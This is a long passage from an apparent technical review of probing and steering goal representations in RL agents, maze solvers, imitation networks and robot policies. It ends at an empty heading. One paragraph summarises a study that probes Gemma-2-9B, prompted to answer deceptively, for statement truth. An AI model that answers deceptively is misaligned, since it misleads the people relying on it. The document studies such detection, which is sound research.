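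An agent that solves a puzzle by an unusual route is clearly not just malfunctioning. The routes that the probes decoded from its activations also changed, including on squares where the team had added no vectors. In the published examples, the team added a direction vector only on the first square of the long path, and the network itself produced the rest of the decoded route along that path.

The 200 levels in each set are 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections, so the effective sample is smaller than 200. The team also kept adding the "never" vector throughout the episode, so the result doesn't show that the agent would stick to its new route if they stopped.

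### Why random vectors sometimes worked

Random vectors sent the agent the long way in about 30% of attempts, but the rate varied widely between vectors. At layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels while others rarely or never succeeded.

These levels have two routes, and the test puts a vector on every square of the short one. A random vector can succeed without resembling "long way round" if it makes the later layers process the short route as blocked or unattractive, because the agent will then take the only other route. A random vector of 32 numbers is also rarely at an exact right angle to the "never" direction, so some will point partly in that direction by chance.

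Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation: when they added only the direction vectors, without the "never" vectors, success fell in both sets of levels, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent plans its own path more by avoiding squares, while direction matters more for the boxes. This may be why random vectors did so badly on boxes at layer 3, although they still succeeded in about 31% of attempts at layers 1 and 2.

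A wrong-direction control would help here. The researchers could leave the "never" vectors in place and add "left" where the long route requires "right". If the agent still took the long route, the "never" vectors alone would account for the steering.

The team also varied the strength of the vectors and the number of squares they changed on the long route. Steering worked less well at very low and very high strengths. Changing up to three squares improved the results when the vectors were weak but worsened them when the vectors were strong. The team included random vectors in these sweeps, so the trained vectors had no advantage from a wider search.

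### Helping the agent solve levels it fails

In a third set of 200 levels, each level has one box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The agent immediately pushes the first box onto the nearby target, which blocks the corridor, so it fails every level. If the researchers make it stand still for a few steps first, it solves the vast majority.

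Steering could replace this extra time. In one version, which worked very well at layer 2, the team added only the vector for the agent stepping onto the target square and into the corridor. The agent pushed the box out of the way even though the vector contains no instruction about the box, so its later computations must have taken into account that the box couldn't end up on a square the agent needed to walk through.

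These levels are useful because the intervention improves the agent's performance, which general damage would rarely do. But a random vector might help by preventing the one fatal push by chance, so the comparison with random vectors is still necessary. At layer 2, the vector for pushing the box aside did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, it did much better than the vector for stepping into the corridor.

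The method also worked on a very different network, a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory, though the team had to make the vectors four times as strong. Steering was very successful at the ResNet's first layer, even though the probes were more accurate at later layers.

### Is the decoded route a plan or a goal?

The routes meet much of Bush and colleagues' definition of a plan. They consist of future moves, they influence what the agent does, and the agent appears to revise them when they would fail. In some levels, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then finds another target for one of them. If a new wall appears across a route, the agent works out a way around it.

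The agent also needs more time to work out longer chains of consequences. In a separate set of corridor levels, it could solve at least half without any delay when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. During those steps, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan for the first box.

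Such a plan serves a goal, and Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent searches for routes that connect boxes to targets. As evidence, they showed it levels with no player, where it couldn't move anything. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, but in some of these levels it later lost them. It also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes, though it had trained only on levels with four.

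This evidence suggests that the search has a consistent aim, but it doesn't show whether or where the network stores that aim. The aim of connecting boxes to targets could be built into the weights that extend the routes, and then no set of activations would correspond to it. The last square of a box's route does identify a subgoal, which is the target for that box. But the steering tests changed the route that the agent or box took, and a test counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level.

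The study therefore shows that the agent uses its plans, but not that steering can give it a different goal. To test whether steering can change the goal, one could add vectors that make a route end on an ordinary square and see whether the agent leaves the box there. If the agent kept correcting the route so that it ended on a target, the goal would be stored somewhere the probe vectors don't affect.

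### A maze agent that tracks its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to changing an agent's destination. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

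Whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner is partly predictable from the maze. In 5,239 mazes where the paths to the two fork, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple classifier given only three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The team looked at pictures of these grids and, without needing a probe, found 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was.

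They tested the channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. If a channel affects the agent only through the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not affect the agent's behavior. In 200 mazes, such replacements changed the agent's most likely move at the fork 11% of the time, compared with 40% for activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The channels evidently carry the location of the cheese to the later layers, along with a little other information.

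As a control, the team did the same with 11 other channels, chosen at random. This table shows how much the action probabilities changed, on average over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese channels. But most of those channels' effect remained even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location.

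### How far could the agent be redirected?

The team then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to a high value. The layer has 32,768 activations, but changing this one often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

To measure this, they took the cheese away, chose each free square in turn as the target, and calculated how likely the agent was to take the direct path there. For a path of t moves, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

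score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This puts long and short paths on the same scale. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. An agent with a 0.695 chance of making each correct move would complete a 10-move path without a mistake only about 3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

The edits made the agent more likely to reach squares at any distance from its usual path to the top right corner, but distant squares remained hard to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The team had also tuned the edits' strength to redirect the agent as well as possible.

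The researchers also steered the agent using whole layers. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference between the activations as a "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it made no difference. They made a similar vector for the top right corner. Adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't repel the agent.

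### Did the edits move the goal or the cheese?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as goal representations. The agent uses them to choose its actions, but it isn't clear that they represent what it is pursuing.

The channels could record only where the cheese appears to be. Raising an activation would then resemble showing the agent cheese that isn't there, and subtracting the cheese vector would resemble hiding the real cheese. The team found that subtracting the vector often had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. This is the false-inventory problem again, in which the agent changes course because it has wrong information, while its goal stays the same.

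The agent sometimes ignores real cheese and goes to the corner, and sometimes ignores a location the researchers have activated. This also supports this interpretation, because a state that represented the agent's current target should be different on those trips. One could check this by recording the channels in mazes where the agent ignores the cheese. If they mark the cheese as strongly as they do when the agent goes to it, they represent a possible goal, and something else determines whether the agent pursues it.

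This is still a form of retargeting, because researchers changed one internal value and the agent used its existing skills to reach a place they chose, at least some of the time.

### What the maze implies about a tie

The maze agent receives a 64-by-64 colour image in which the cheese is visible. A probe on the 11 channels would locate the cheese very well, but so would a small classifier trained on the image. Both would probably be nearly 100% accurate.

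Bush inferred from a similar tie between probe and baseline that his Craftax agent doesn't represent explicit goals. The same inference would be wrong for the maze agent and its cheese, because changing one activation redirects that agent. An agent would naturally represent a visible goal by copying its location from the observation into a form that later layers can use, and a baseline will always match a probe on such a copy.

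When a goal is visible, most of the evidence that an agent represents it has to come from the steering test. This makes the missing details of Bush's failed steering in Craftax more important.

A probe could still beat a baseline on the maze agent if it were trained on a different label, for example to predict, at the fork or earlier, whether the agent will go to the cheese or the corner. The three distances already predict this with 82.4% accuracy, so the probe would have to beat both that and a classifier trained on the whole image.

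### Subgoals in networks that imitate

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025) goes further in getting a network to pursue new sequences of goals. Its networks learned to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents that visited coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls. Some recordings came from a grid world and others from a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant".

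Linear probes could read the expert's current subgoal from the grid-world network, although the subgoal was never labelled in the recordings. The probes assigned increasing probability to the correct subgoal as a trip went on. They also improved from the first layers up to layer 4 of 6, and still did well in the last two. This would be expected if the network infers the subgoal from the expert's movements. A fair observation baseline would therefore need those past movements too, since a few steps towards a red square already reveal a lot about the subgoal.

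To control the network, the researchers didn't add the probe directions. They froze its weights and trained a separate matrix U for each subgoal, which changes the activations e at one layer:

e′ = e + Ue

They trained each matrix on labelled recordings so that, with the matrix in place, the network would predict the actions of an expert heading for that subgoal. For a new task, they switched on the matrices in the right order, using the true subgoal at each step. The network then completed a high proportion of tasks in which the subgoals came in new orders and the sequences were longer than any in training. This worked best when the matrix acted near the middle of the network, even though the probes could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer.

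Next, the researchers replaced the hand-operated switch with a metacontroller, another network that learned to produce the matrices without subgoal labels. During training, it had access to the whole recording, including future steps. It learned to keep one matrix for several steps and change to another roughly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose among these longer stretches of behaviour instead of single actions. This solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary fine-tuning failed.

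### How a trained controller differs from a probe direction

Adding a probe direction changes the activations by the same amount in every situation. The effect of a matrix depends on what the activations already are. In the simplest case, U consists of two vectors, v and w, and the formula becomes

e′ = e + (v · e)w

The network still receives a push along w, but the size of the push depends on how far the activations point along v. The push can be zero in one situation and reversed in another. A full matrix can combine many such pushes.

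The larger difference is in how they are trained. A probe direction comes from a classifier that never influenced the agent's behaviour, so if the direction steers the agent, it probably corresponds to something the agent was already using. The matrices, by contrast, are trained to produce the desired behaviour. Their success shows that a small change in the middle of the network is enough to make the agent head for a given place, and that the network already had most of the skills it needed. It doesn't show that the matrices act on the same subgoal representation that the probes read.

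This is similar to the question about Bush's weight transplants, where fine-tuning might have created the goals he found. The case for an existing representation is somewhat stronger here, because the matrices also work in sequences they weren't trained on. A matrix that only attached a fixed series of moves to a familiar situation should have failed when the order changed.

It is also unclear whose goal the probes found. The network learned to predict what the expert would do, so they may have found its estimate of the expert's subgoal. When the network itself chooses the moves, though, that estimate could act as a goal by determining where the network goes. To test this, one could add the probe directions at the middle layer of the same frozen network, count how many of the new sequences it completes, and compare that count with the results for the trained matrices and for random vectors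 of the same size.

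## Why do probe accuracy and steering come apart?

Researchers trained accurate probes on both the Sokoban and Craftax agents, but the probe directions steered only the Sokoban agent. Probe training selects the direction that best predicts a label, but the policy may not respond to that direction at all, even when it uses the same information. An example with just two activations shows how this can happen.

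### A perfect probe that cannot steer

Suppose one layer of the toy agent has only two activations. Let g be +1 when the agent is after the rock and −1 when it is after the tree. Let n be noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, which could come from anything unrelated to the goal, such as the brightness of the room. The activations are

(g + n, n)

The best linear probe subtracts the second activation from the first. Its weights are (1, −1), its output is (g + n) − n = g, and it is always right. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, finds this direction. (The formula multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the noise covariance. That inverse exists only if each activation also has a little noise of its own, and as this extra noise shrinks, the answer approaches (1, −1).)

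Now suppose the policy adds the two activations instead. Its weights are (1, 1), so it computes g + 2n. It walks to the rock if the result is positive and to the tree if negative. The term 2n has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it outweighs the goal only when it is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction. The policy follows the goal about 98% of the time. Training could easily leave the weights at these values, since better weights would improve only the other 2% of trips.

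This agent has a goal in its activations and uses it. But steering with the probe direction changes the policy's reading by 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, at any strength. What does work is the difference between the class means. The average activations are (1, 0) on rock trips and (−1, 0) on tree trips, so the difference is (2, 0), and adding it raises the reading by 2. The table shows an agent that is after the tree, with n = 0:

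| Vector added | Activations | Probe's output | Policy's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1, tree | −1, tree |
| Probe direction, (1, −1) | (0, −1) | +1, rock | −1, tree |
| Difference of means, (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +1, rock | +1, rock |
| Policy's own weights, (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1, tree | +1, rock |

Removing the probe direction also fails. Subtracting the activations' component along (1, −1) leaves both activations equal to g/2 + n. Their sum is still g + 2n, so the agent behaves as before. A new probe can still recover the goal with 98% accuracy.

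### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, and Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give nearly the same example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel of a brain recording contains the brain signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and another contains only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

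Haufe and colleagues distinguish the filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from the activation pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in the data. For a signal s, data x and noise ε:

pattern a: x = as + ε

filter w: w · x ≈ s

A linear probe is a filter. In the two-activation agent, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because the goal changes only the first activation. With two classes, the pattern points along the difference between the class means. The filter can give most of its weight to a channel that carries no signal. In another example, only the first channel differs between the two classes, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight to cancel noise that the channels share.

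One can compute the pattern from a trained probe and the covariance of the activations, Σ. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity. For a single probe vector it is

a = Σw / Var(w · x)

In the toy agent, the two activations have variances of 1.0625 and 0.0625 and a covariance of 0.0625. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the probe's weights, (1, −1), gives (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of the probe's output, which is 1, leaves the pattern at (1, 0), as expected.

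Patterns have an advantage over filters for steering if the policy uses a weighted sum of the activations, r · x. The average value of this sum differs between rock trips and tree trips by r · (μ_rock − μ_tree), where each μ is the average activation for that class. If the sum follows the goal on average, this difference isn't zero, and adding μ_rock − μ_tree to the activations shifts the sum by exactly that amount. Adding the filter isn't guaranteed to have a similar effect. Real policies are nonlinear, so the pattern is worth trying but may not work.

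The pattern also contains everything that tends to accompany the goal, so adding it may produce the false inventory described earlier. Researchers can reduce this problem by computing the means on balanced trips.

After the probe directions failed to steer the Craftax agent, Bush could easily have tried steering with the difference of means, which needs only the activations and labels already collected.

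### Other reasons for a null result

Even a well-chosen vector can fail to change the behaviour of an agent that has a goal. Each of the likely reasons calls for a different experiment:

| Possible reason | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer or position | Replace all the activations at one layer with those from a trip with another goal, layer by layer, and see where behaviour changes |
| Wrong strength | Try a range of strengths, and measure the change in action probabilities as well as the destination |
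| Redundant copies | Steer every place where a probe finds the goal at the same time |
| Backup components | Check whether probes on later layers still find the old goal after steering |
| The agent recomputes its goal from each new observation | Compare a single addition with one at every step, and check at the next step whether the old goal has returned |

A network may represent a feature in several places, so changing one copy leaves the others intact. It may also contain backup components that are normally inactive but take over when the usual ones change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) mention both possibilities in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

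Recomputing the goal is especially likely in agents because they receive a new observation at every step. The toy agent sees its empty inventory again one step after a researcher has set its goal to "rock". If it works out its goal from the inventory each time, a single addition will affect one action at most. Such an agent represents a goal, but the goal doesn't persist. To test this, the researcher could leave the inventory out of the agent's observations after steering and see whether the new goal lasts.

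The remaining possibility is that the agent doesn't use the information. Some robot policies, for example, seem not to use written instructions that a probe can decode. A failed steering test supports this explanation only to the extent that other experiments have made the alternatives unlikely.

### Can one agent tell where another is going?

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) trained an accurate probe but almost completely failed to steer the agents. He trained two agents to walk through three corridors to separate goals on a 9-by-7 grid. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide in a bottleneck. They share the weights of one network, a modified version of the Sokoban agent's, but each has its own memory of 2,016 numbers.

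A linear probe on agent A's memory predicted which corridor agent B would take. Its F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about the same as guessing, to 0.903 by step five. Cao takes this as proof that the memory contains recoverable information about B's intent.

But both agents start at the bottom of the grid, and A can see which corridor B is walking towards. By step five, B's position alone might predict its corridor with an F1 of 0.9. Cao's post reports no observation baseline, so we can't tell how much of the probe's score comes from B's visible position.

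Cao also worries that the shared weights could make B's intent decodable even if A infers nothing. This is less of a concern because the probe did no better than guessing at step zero, before B moved. If the shared weights had leaked B's private goal into A's memory, the probe should have done better than that.

To test whether A uses the information, he scaled the probe vector for one corridor to the size of the memory state and added it to that state during an episode. A's action probabilities changed slightly at that step, but A then behaved as before. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor changed the probabilities more than a random vector did (1.35 times as much).

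Cao thinks the policy probably reads a different direction from the one the probe found, as in the two-activation example. This is plausible, but he didn't test it, which he could have done by steering with the difference of means. Another possible explanation is that A has its own goal, so B's destination should matter to it mainly when the two might collide. At most steps, a false prediction of B wouldn't change what A does, even if A relied completely on that prediction. A better test would be to add the vector just before A enters the corridor in question and count how often A waits.

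### Removing directions from a puzzle solver

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed probe directions instead of adding them. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a 27-million-weight network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising a "high-level" and a "low-level" internal state. It produces a complete solution and isn't an agent, but the same question about what probes find applies to it.

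Their probes predicted properties of the network's current solution, such as whether a Sudoku cell breaks a rule or whether a route through a maze is valid. Many were about 90% accurate by the final step. The researchers then removed a probe direction from the state z, using a version of the vector scaled to length 1, ŵ:

z′ = z − (z · ŵ)ŵ

On both Sudoku and mazes, this changed performance about as little as removing random directions. But performance depends heavily on the states themselves. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing it at the last step with the state from a different puzzle lowered the share by 66.7 points.

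Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network's computation doesn't depend specifically on the probe directions. The network may still use the information, because removing one direction can leave the same information in the rest of the state, as it does in the two-activation agent.

Their data suggest that many directions would work equally well for a probe. They trained each probe five times and compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and averages about 0.035 in absolute value for random ones in this space. Probes that predicted from the high-level state whether a maze cell is a dead end were 83.5% accurate, but their directions had an average cosine of only 0.02. The network could be using at most one of these nearly unrelated directions, and removing it would leave others that a probe could use to read the same label.

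Some of the accuracies are also less impressive than they look. The probe for valid maze routes was right 95.7% of the time, but the network's routes were valid in about 92% of mazes, so always answering "valid" would score about 92%. The probe for correct Sudoku cells scored 82.5%, but the network got 81.8% of cells right in a separate test of 1,000 puzzles, so always answering "correct" might score nearly as well. Rodrigues and Kang don't give class frequencies alongside these scores. For labels like these, the probe may have found very little, in which case removing its direction would have little effect.

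### Used but barely decodable

A probe can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this error and the reverse in a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. This kind of network divides the image into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. It makes its prediction from an additional token, the CLS token. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. They also copied tokens from one image to another to see whether the network's prediction changed.

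In the final layers, probes on tokens that contained an object predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but copying these tokens had no effect, presumably because little or no computation remained to carry their contents to the CLS token. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, yet copying it changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing new information into it. Steering would fail in much the same way on an agent that recomputes its goal.

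The object tokens in the middle layers showed the opposite mismatch. Probes predicted the count poorly from these tokens, but copying one from one image to another could change the network's answer. For example, when one image contained shapes A and B and another contained only A, in the same place, copying A's token from the first image to the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the second image already contained A.

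The copied token probably held only part of the count. When the source image had three shapes and the target had one, copying the token of the shape they shared raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Copying also transfers everything in a token, so the part that changed the answer may not match the probe's label. A goal probe could similarly fail because the agent represents its goal in pieces that don't correspond to "tree" and "rock".

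### Which parts of a probe vector matter?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer deceptively, to predict whether a factual statement is true. They broke the probe vector into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features, few of which are active at once. They then ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each aligns with the probe vector, and separately by how strongly each affects the model's choice between "True" and "False".

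Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Part of this gap is expected, since the researchers had selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller on statements they hadn't used for the rankings, at 12.2% versus 8.5%.

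Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of answers. When the researchers also considered how active each feature was, removing the 16 features they selected changed 17.6%. The probe's weights alone don't show how much each feature varies in practice, which resembles the difference between a filter and a pattern.

### When steering works for the wrong reason

Successful steering can be as misleading as failed steering, because it can redirect an agent without changing its goal. In the two-activation example, adding the policy's own weights, (1, 1), changes the activations to (0, 1) and sends the agent to the rock. This combination would normally require noise four standard deviations above its average. The probe still outputs "tree", which is right in a sense, because an agent whose goal is the tree would have these activations if its noise were that extreme.

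One can detect this by comparing the steered activations with those from ordinary trips to the rock. Adding the difference of means passes this test because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), the average activation on rock trips.

A vector may also act almost directly on the agent's output. If the rock was usually on the right, a direction near the last layer that predicts "rock" may represent little more than "step right". Starting the agent on different sides of the rock would reveal this, because a vector that makes the rock the agent's goal should lead to a different first step from each side.

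A third possibility is that steering activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues studied a method called subspace patching, which takes the activations b from one run and changes them along a direction v, of length 1, to match the activations a from another run:

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v

Suppose a = (1, 0) comes from a rock trip and b = (−1, 0) from a tree trip. The first coordinate depends on the goal, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect later layers, but it is always 0 in normal operation. Neither can explain the agent's normal behaviour. Let v be (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two coordinates. The patch adds (1, 1) to b and produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the agent may change course.

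This false success would pass some good controls. Patching from another tree trip would do nothing, so the effect would look specific to the goal. The size of the change would not raise suspicion either, because the patch has a length of 1.41, while the natural difference between the trips has a length of 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch of this kind is never longer than the natural difference.

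Replacing the entire activation does expose it. This turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), so the second activation stays at 0, and behaviour doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model completing sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a present to". They trained a direction in one layer to influence which name the model preferred. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing all of that component's activations increased it slightly, by 8%.

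Researchers disagree about whether this is an illusion. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues describe an alternative in which two parts of the layer both represent the feature and normally cancel out, though they consider it implausible that this would happen in so many layers. An unusual pathway may be good enough if the aim is only to control the network, but a pathway that never varies in normal operation can't explain why an agent normally goes to the rock.

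Ordinary probe directions are less vulnerable to this problem, because an activation that never varies doesn't help a probe make predictions. The risk is greater when researchers train the intervention itself to change behaviour, as with the matrices that controlled the imitation networks. Such training can also find real representations. On the same sentence task, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction elsewhere in the model and confirmed with further experiments that the model relied on it.

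### When must a probe direction steer?

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that a probe direction will steer these models under certain conditions. The models control robots using camera images and a written instruction. The theory concerns a physical quantity ψ, such as the height of a mug after the robot has carried out a short sequence of actions u. Let λ be the model's internal representation and S(u) a list of numbers that summarises the actions.

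The first condition is that a linear probe predicts the outcome of every possible action sequence without error. For some fixed matrix L,

ψ(u) = λ · L S(u)

The second is that the policy uses the same representation in a particular way to assign probabilities to action sequences:

π(u) ∝ μ(u) exp(λ · S(u))

Here μ(u) is a fixed starting preference. The steering direction is d = Lᵀλ, where Lᵀ is the transpose of L, so the first condition says that d · S(u) equals ψ(u). Adding αd to the representation then gives

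π_α(u) ∝ π(u) exp(αψ(u))

Steering shifts probability toward action sequences with higher ψ. Suppose the robot is equally likely to leave a mug on the table or lift it by 1 cm. With α = 1, the odds of lifting it become e to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to 73%. As α increases, the average of ψ rises at a rate equal to its variance under the policy. A variance is never negative, so positive steering can't lower the average, but it has no effect if every action the robot might choose leads to the same result.

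The second condition is very strict because it requires the policy to use the representation in the same coordinates as the probe. The two-activation agent violates it because its choice depends on the sum of the activations, while the probe uses their difference. Ordinary probes also fall short of the first condition, since they predict a label from the current activations without taking alternative actions into account.

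Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions don't hold, using a trained robot model called OpenVLA-OFT. In a simulated task, it had to put a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates. They steered the representation just before the action head, the small network that turns it into movements. The table shows the median change in millimetres between strong negative and strong positive steering, over 20 situations for each quantity:

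| Quantity to increase | Probe for current value | Probe for effect of actions | Same probe, through action head | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of white mug | −2.2 | +2.1 | +12.9 | −0.6 |
| Height of other mug | −2.1 | +5.5 | +11.2 | −1.0 |
| Closeness of white mug to plate | −11.3 | +7.6 | +11.9 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of gripper to white mug | 0.0 | +5.3 | +8.9 | +0.2 |

An ordinary probe for the current value often steered the wrong way, even when it was accurate. The probes for the heights of the two mugs accounted for about 96% of the variance, yet adding their directions lowered both mugs. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the policy may compensate for what it perceives. A robot that perceives its mug as too high would lower it, so this may be another false-inventory problem.

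The most effective direction combined the probe for the effect of actions with the action head's Jacobian, which describes how each movement changes with each part of the representation. Across the seven quantities tested, this direction worked as intended in 138 of 140 situations and nearly matched the best direction found with the simulator.

This is strong evidence that the robot can be controlled but weaker evidence about its goals, because the method finds changes to the representation that will produce the desired movements. In the two-activation agent, the same approach would find (1, 1), the policy's own weights. When Jeong and colleagues steered repeatedly for 2.4 seconds to bring the gripper closer to the yellow-and-white mug, the gripper's final distance from that mug fell from 26.9 to 24.1 cm, but the robot still went to the white mug first.

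## What do the tests show in agents whose goals are given in words?

Many agents receive their goal as text, such as an instruction naming the object a robot should fetch or a prompt describing a language model's task. These words are part of the agent's input, so a probe that recovers the goal from the activations may only be detecting those words. This problem arises in three 2026 studies, which tested robot policies, a language model in a grid world, and a language model doing household tasks. All three trained successful probes, but none gave an agent a new goal by steering along a direction that a probe had found. The robots mostly fetched the wrong object even though probes could identify the right one from their activations.

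### The prompt-text baseline

Suppose the toy agent gets an instruction at the start of each trip, either "go to the tree" or "go to the rock". A program that looks for the word "rock" can identify the named object every time. A probe on the activations can at best match this baseline. The probe would also score well on an agent that ignores its instructions, as long as the activations still contain some information about the word.

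The control for this is a prompt-text baseline, a classifier trained on the text the network received. The simplest version counts words. A stronger one uses a separate language model to turn the text into a vector. If the agent acts over many steps, the baseline also needs the transcript so far, including the agent's actions, the environment's replies and any written reasoning. The comparison is most informative when the text doesn't state the label outright, for example when the label is the object the agent will actually reach.

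*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* includes baselines of this kind. Its probes predicted when an agent needed to compress its history and when it needed to recall something from it, with AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.780. Word counts reached only 0.616 and 0.610, and text vectors from a language model 0.546 and 0.594. The text baselines used a shortened history with only the two latest exchanges. When the network received the same shortened history, its probes still reached 0.776 and 0.761, so they beat the text baselines on roughly equal terms. A stronger text baseline might close the gap, since the labels came from a language model that annotated the trajectories.

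A probe on the network's input layer can't replace a text baseline. *When Attention Closes* (Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gave language models facts or rules at the start of a long conversation and trained probes to predict whether the model would later recall or follow them. The probes reached AUROCs of up to 0.99, while a probe on the input embedding, the vector that represents a token before any processing, did no better than chance. But the embedding came from only the position just before the model's reply. A chat prompt normally ends with the same marker, so the embedding there contains nothing about the conversation and the baseline was bound to fail. A classifier trained on the text of the whole conversation might have done much better.

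A more direct test changes only the goal. In the toy room, the researcher would replace "tree" with "rock" in the instruction and keep the room, the inventory and the agent's starting square the same. If the agent still walks to the tree, the word in the instruction doesn't determine where it goes, however accurately a probe can decode that word.

### Robots that fetch the old object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four robot policies. Two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models, the type that Jeong and colleagues steered. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

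The simulated tests used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten tasks in which a robot arm puts a grocery item into a basket. With the original instructions, the policies succeeded in 98.2% to 100% of trials. Jiang and colleagues then changed only the name of the item, for example from ketchup to milk. The new item was visible, within reach, and present in the training data. They repeated the test with real robots in six scenes. The table shows the results in per cent, where "went for" means that the robot made a committed approach to an object or tried to handle it:

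| Setting | Policy | Went for named object | Went for original object | Finished task with named object | Finished task with original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
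| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

The robots could still complete tasks, but they usually did the one associated with the scene instead of the one in the instruction. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets pair each scene with one task, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone. This is another example of task structure, and you can't see it in ordinary success rates because they are measured where the scene and instruction agree.

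The instructions still had some effect on the policies' behavior. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, a set that varies what the robot should do, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, and the other three policies also fell to 12% or less. Replacing only the nouns with random ones reduced π0.5's success rate less, to 96.6% on LIBERO-Object and 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal.

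π0.5 finished the original LIBERO-Object task 96.6% of the time when the instruction contained random nouns, but 69.5% of the time when it named another object in the scene. Naming a visible object therefore seems to influence π0.5 somewhat, though it disrupts the original task more often than it produces the new one. For the other three policies, the two rates differ by less than 4 percentage points.

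### What the robot probes add

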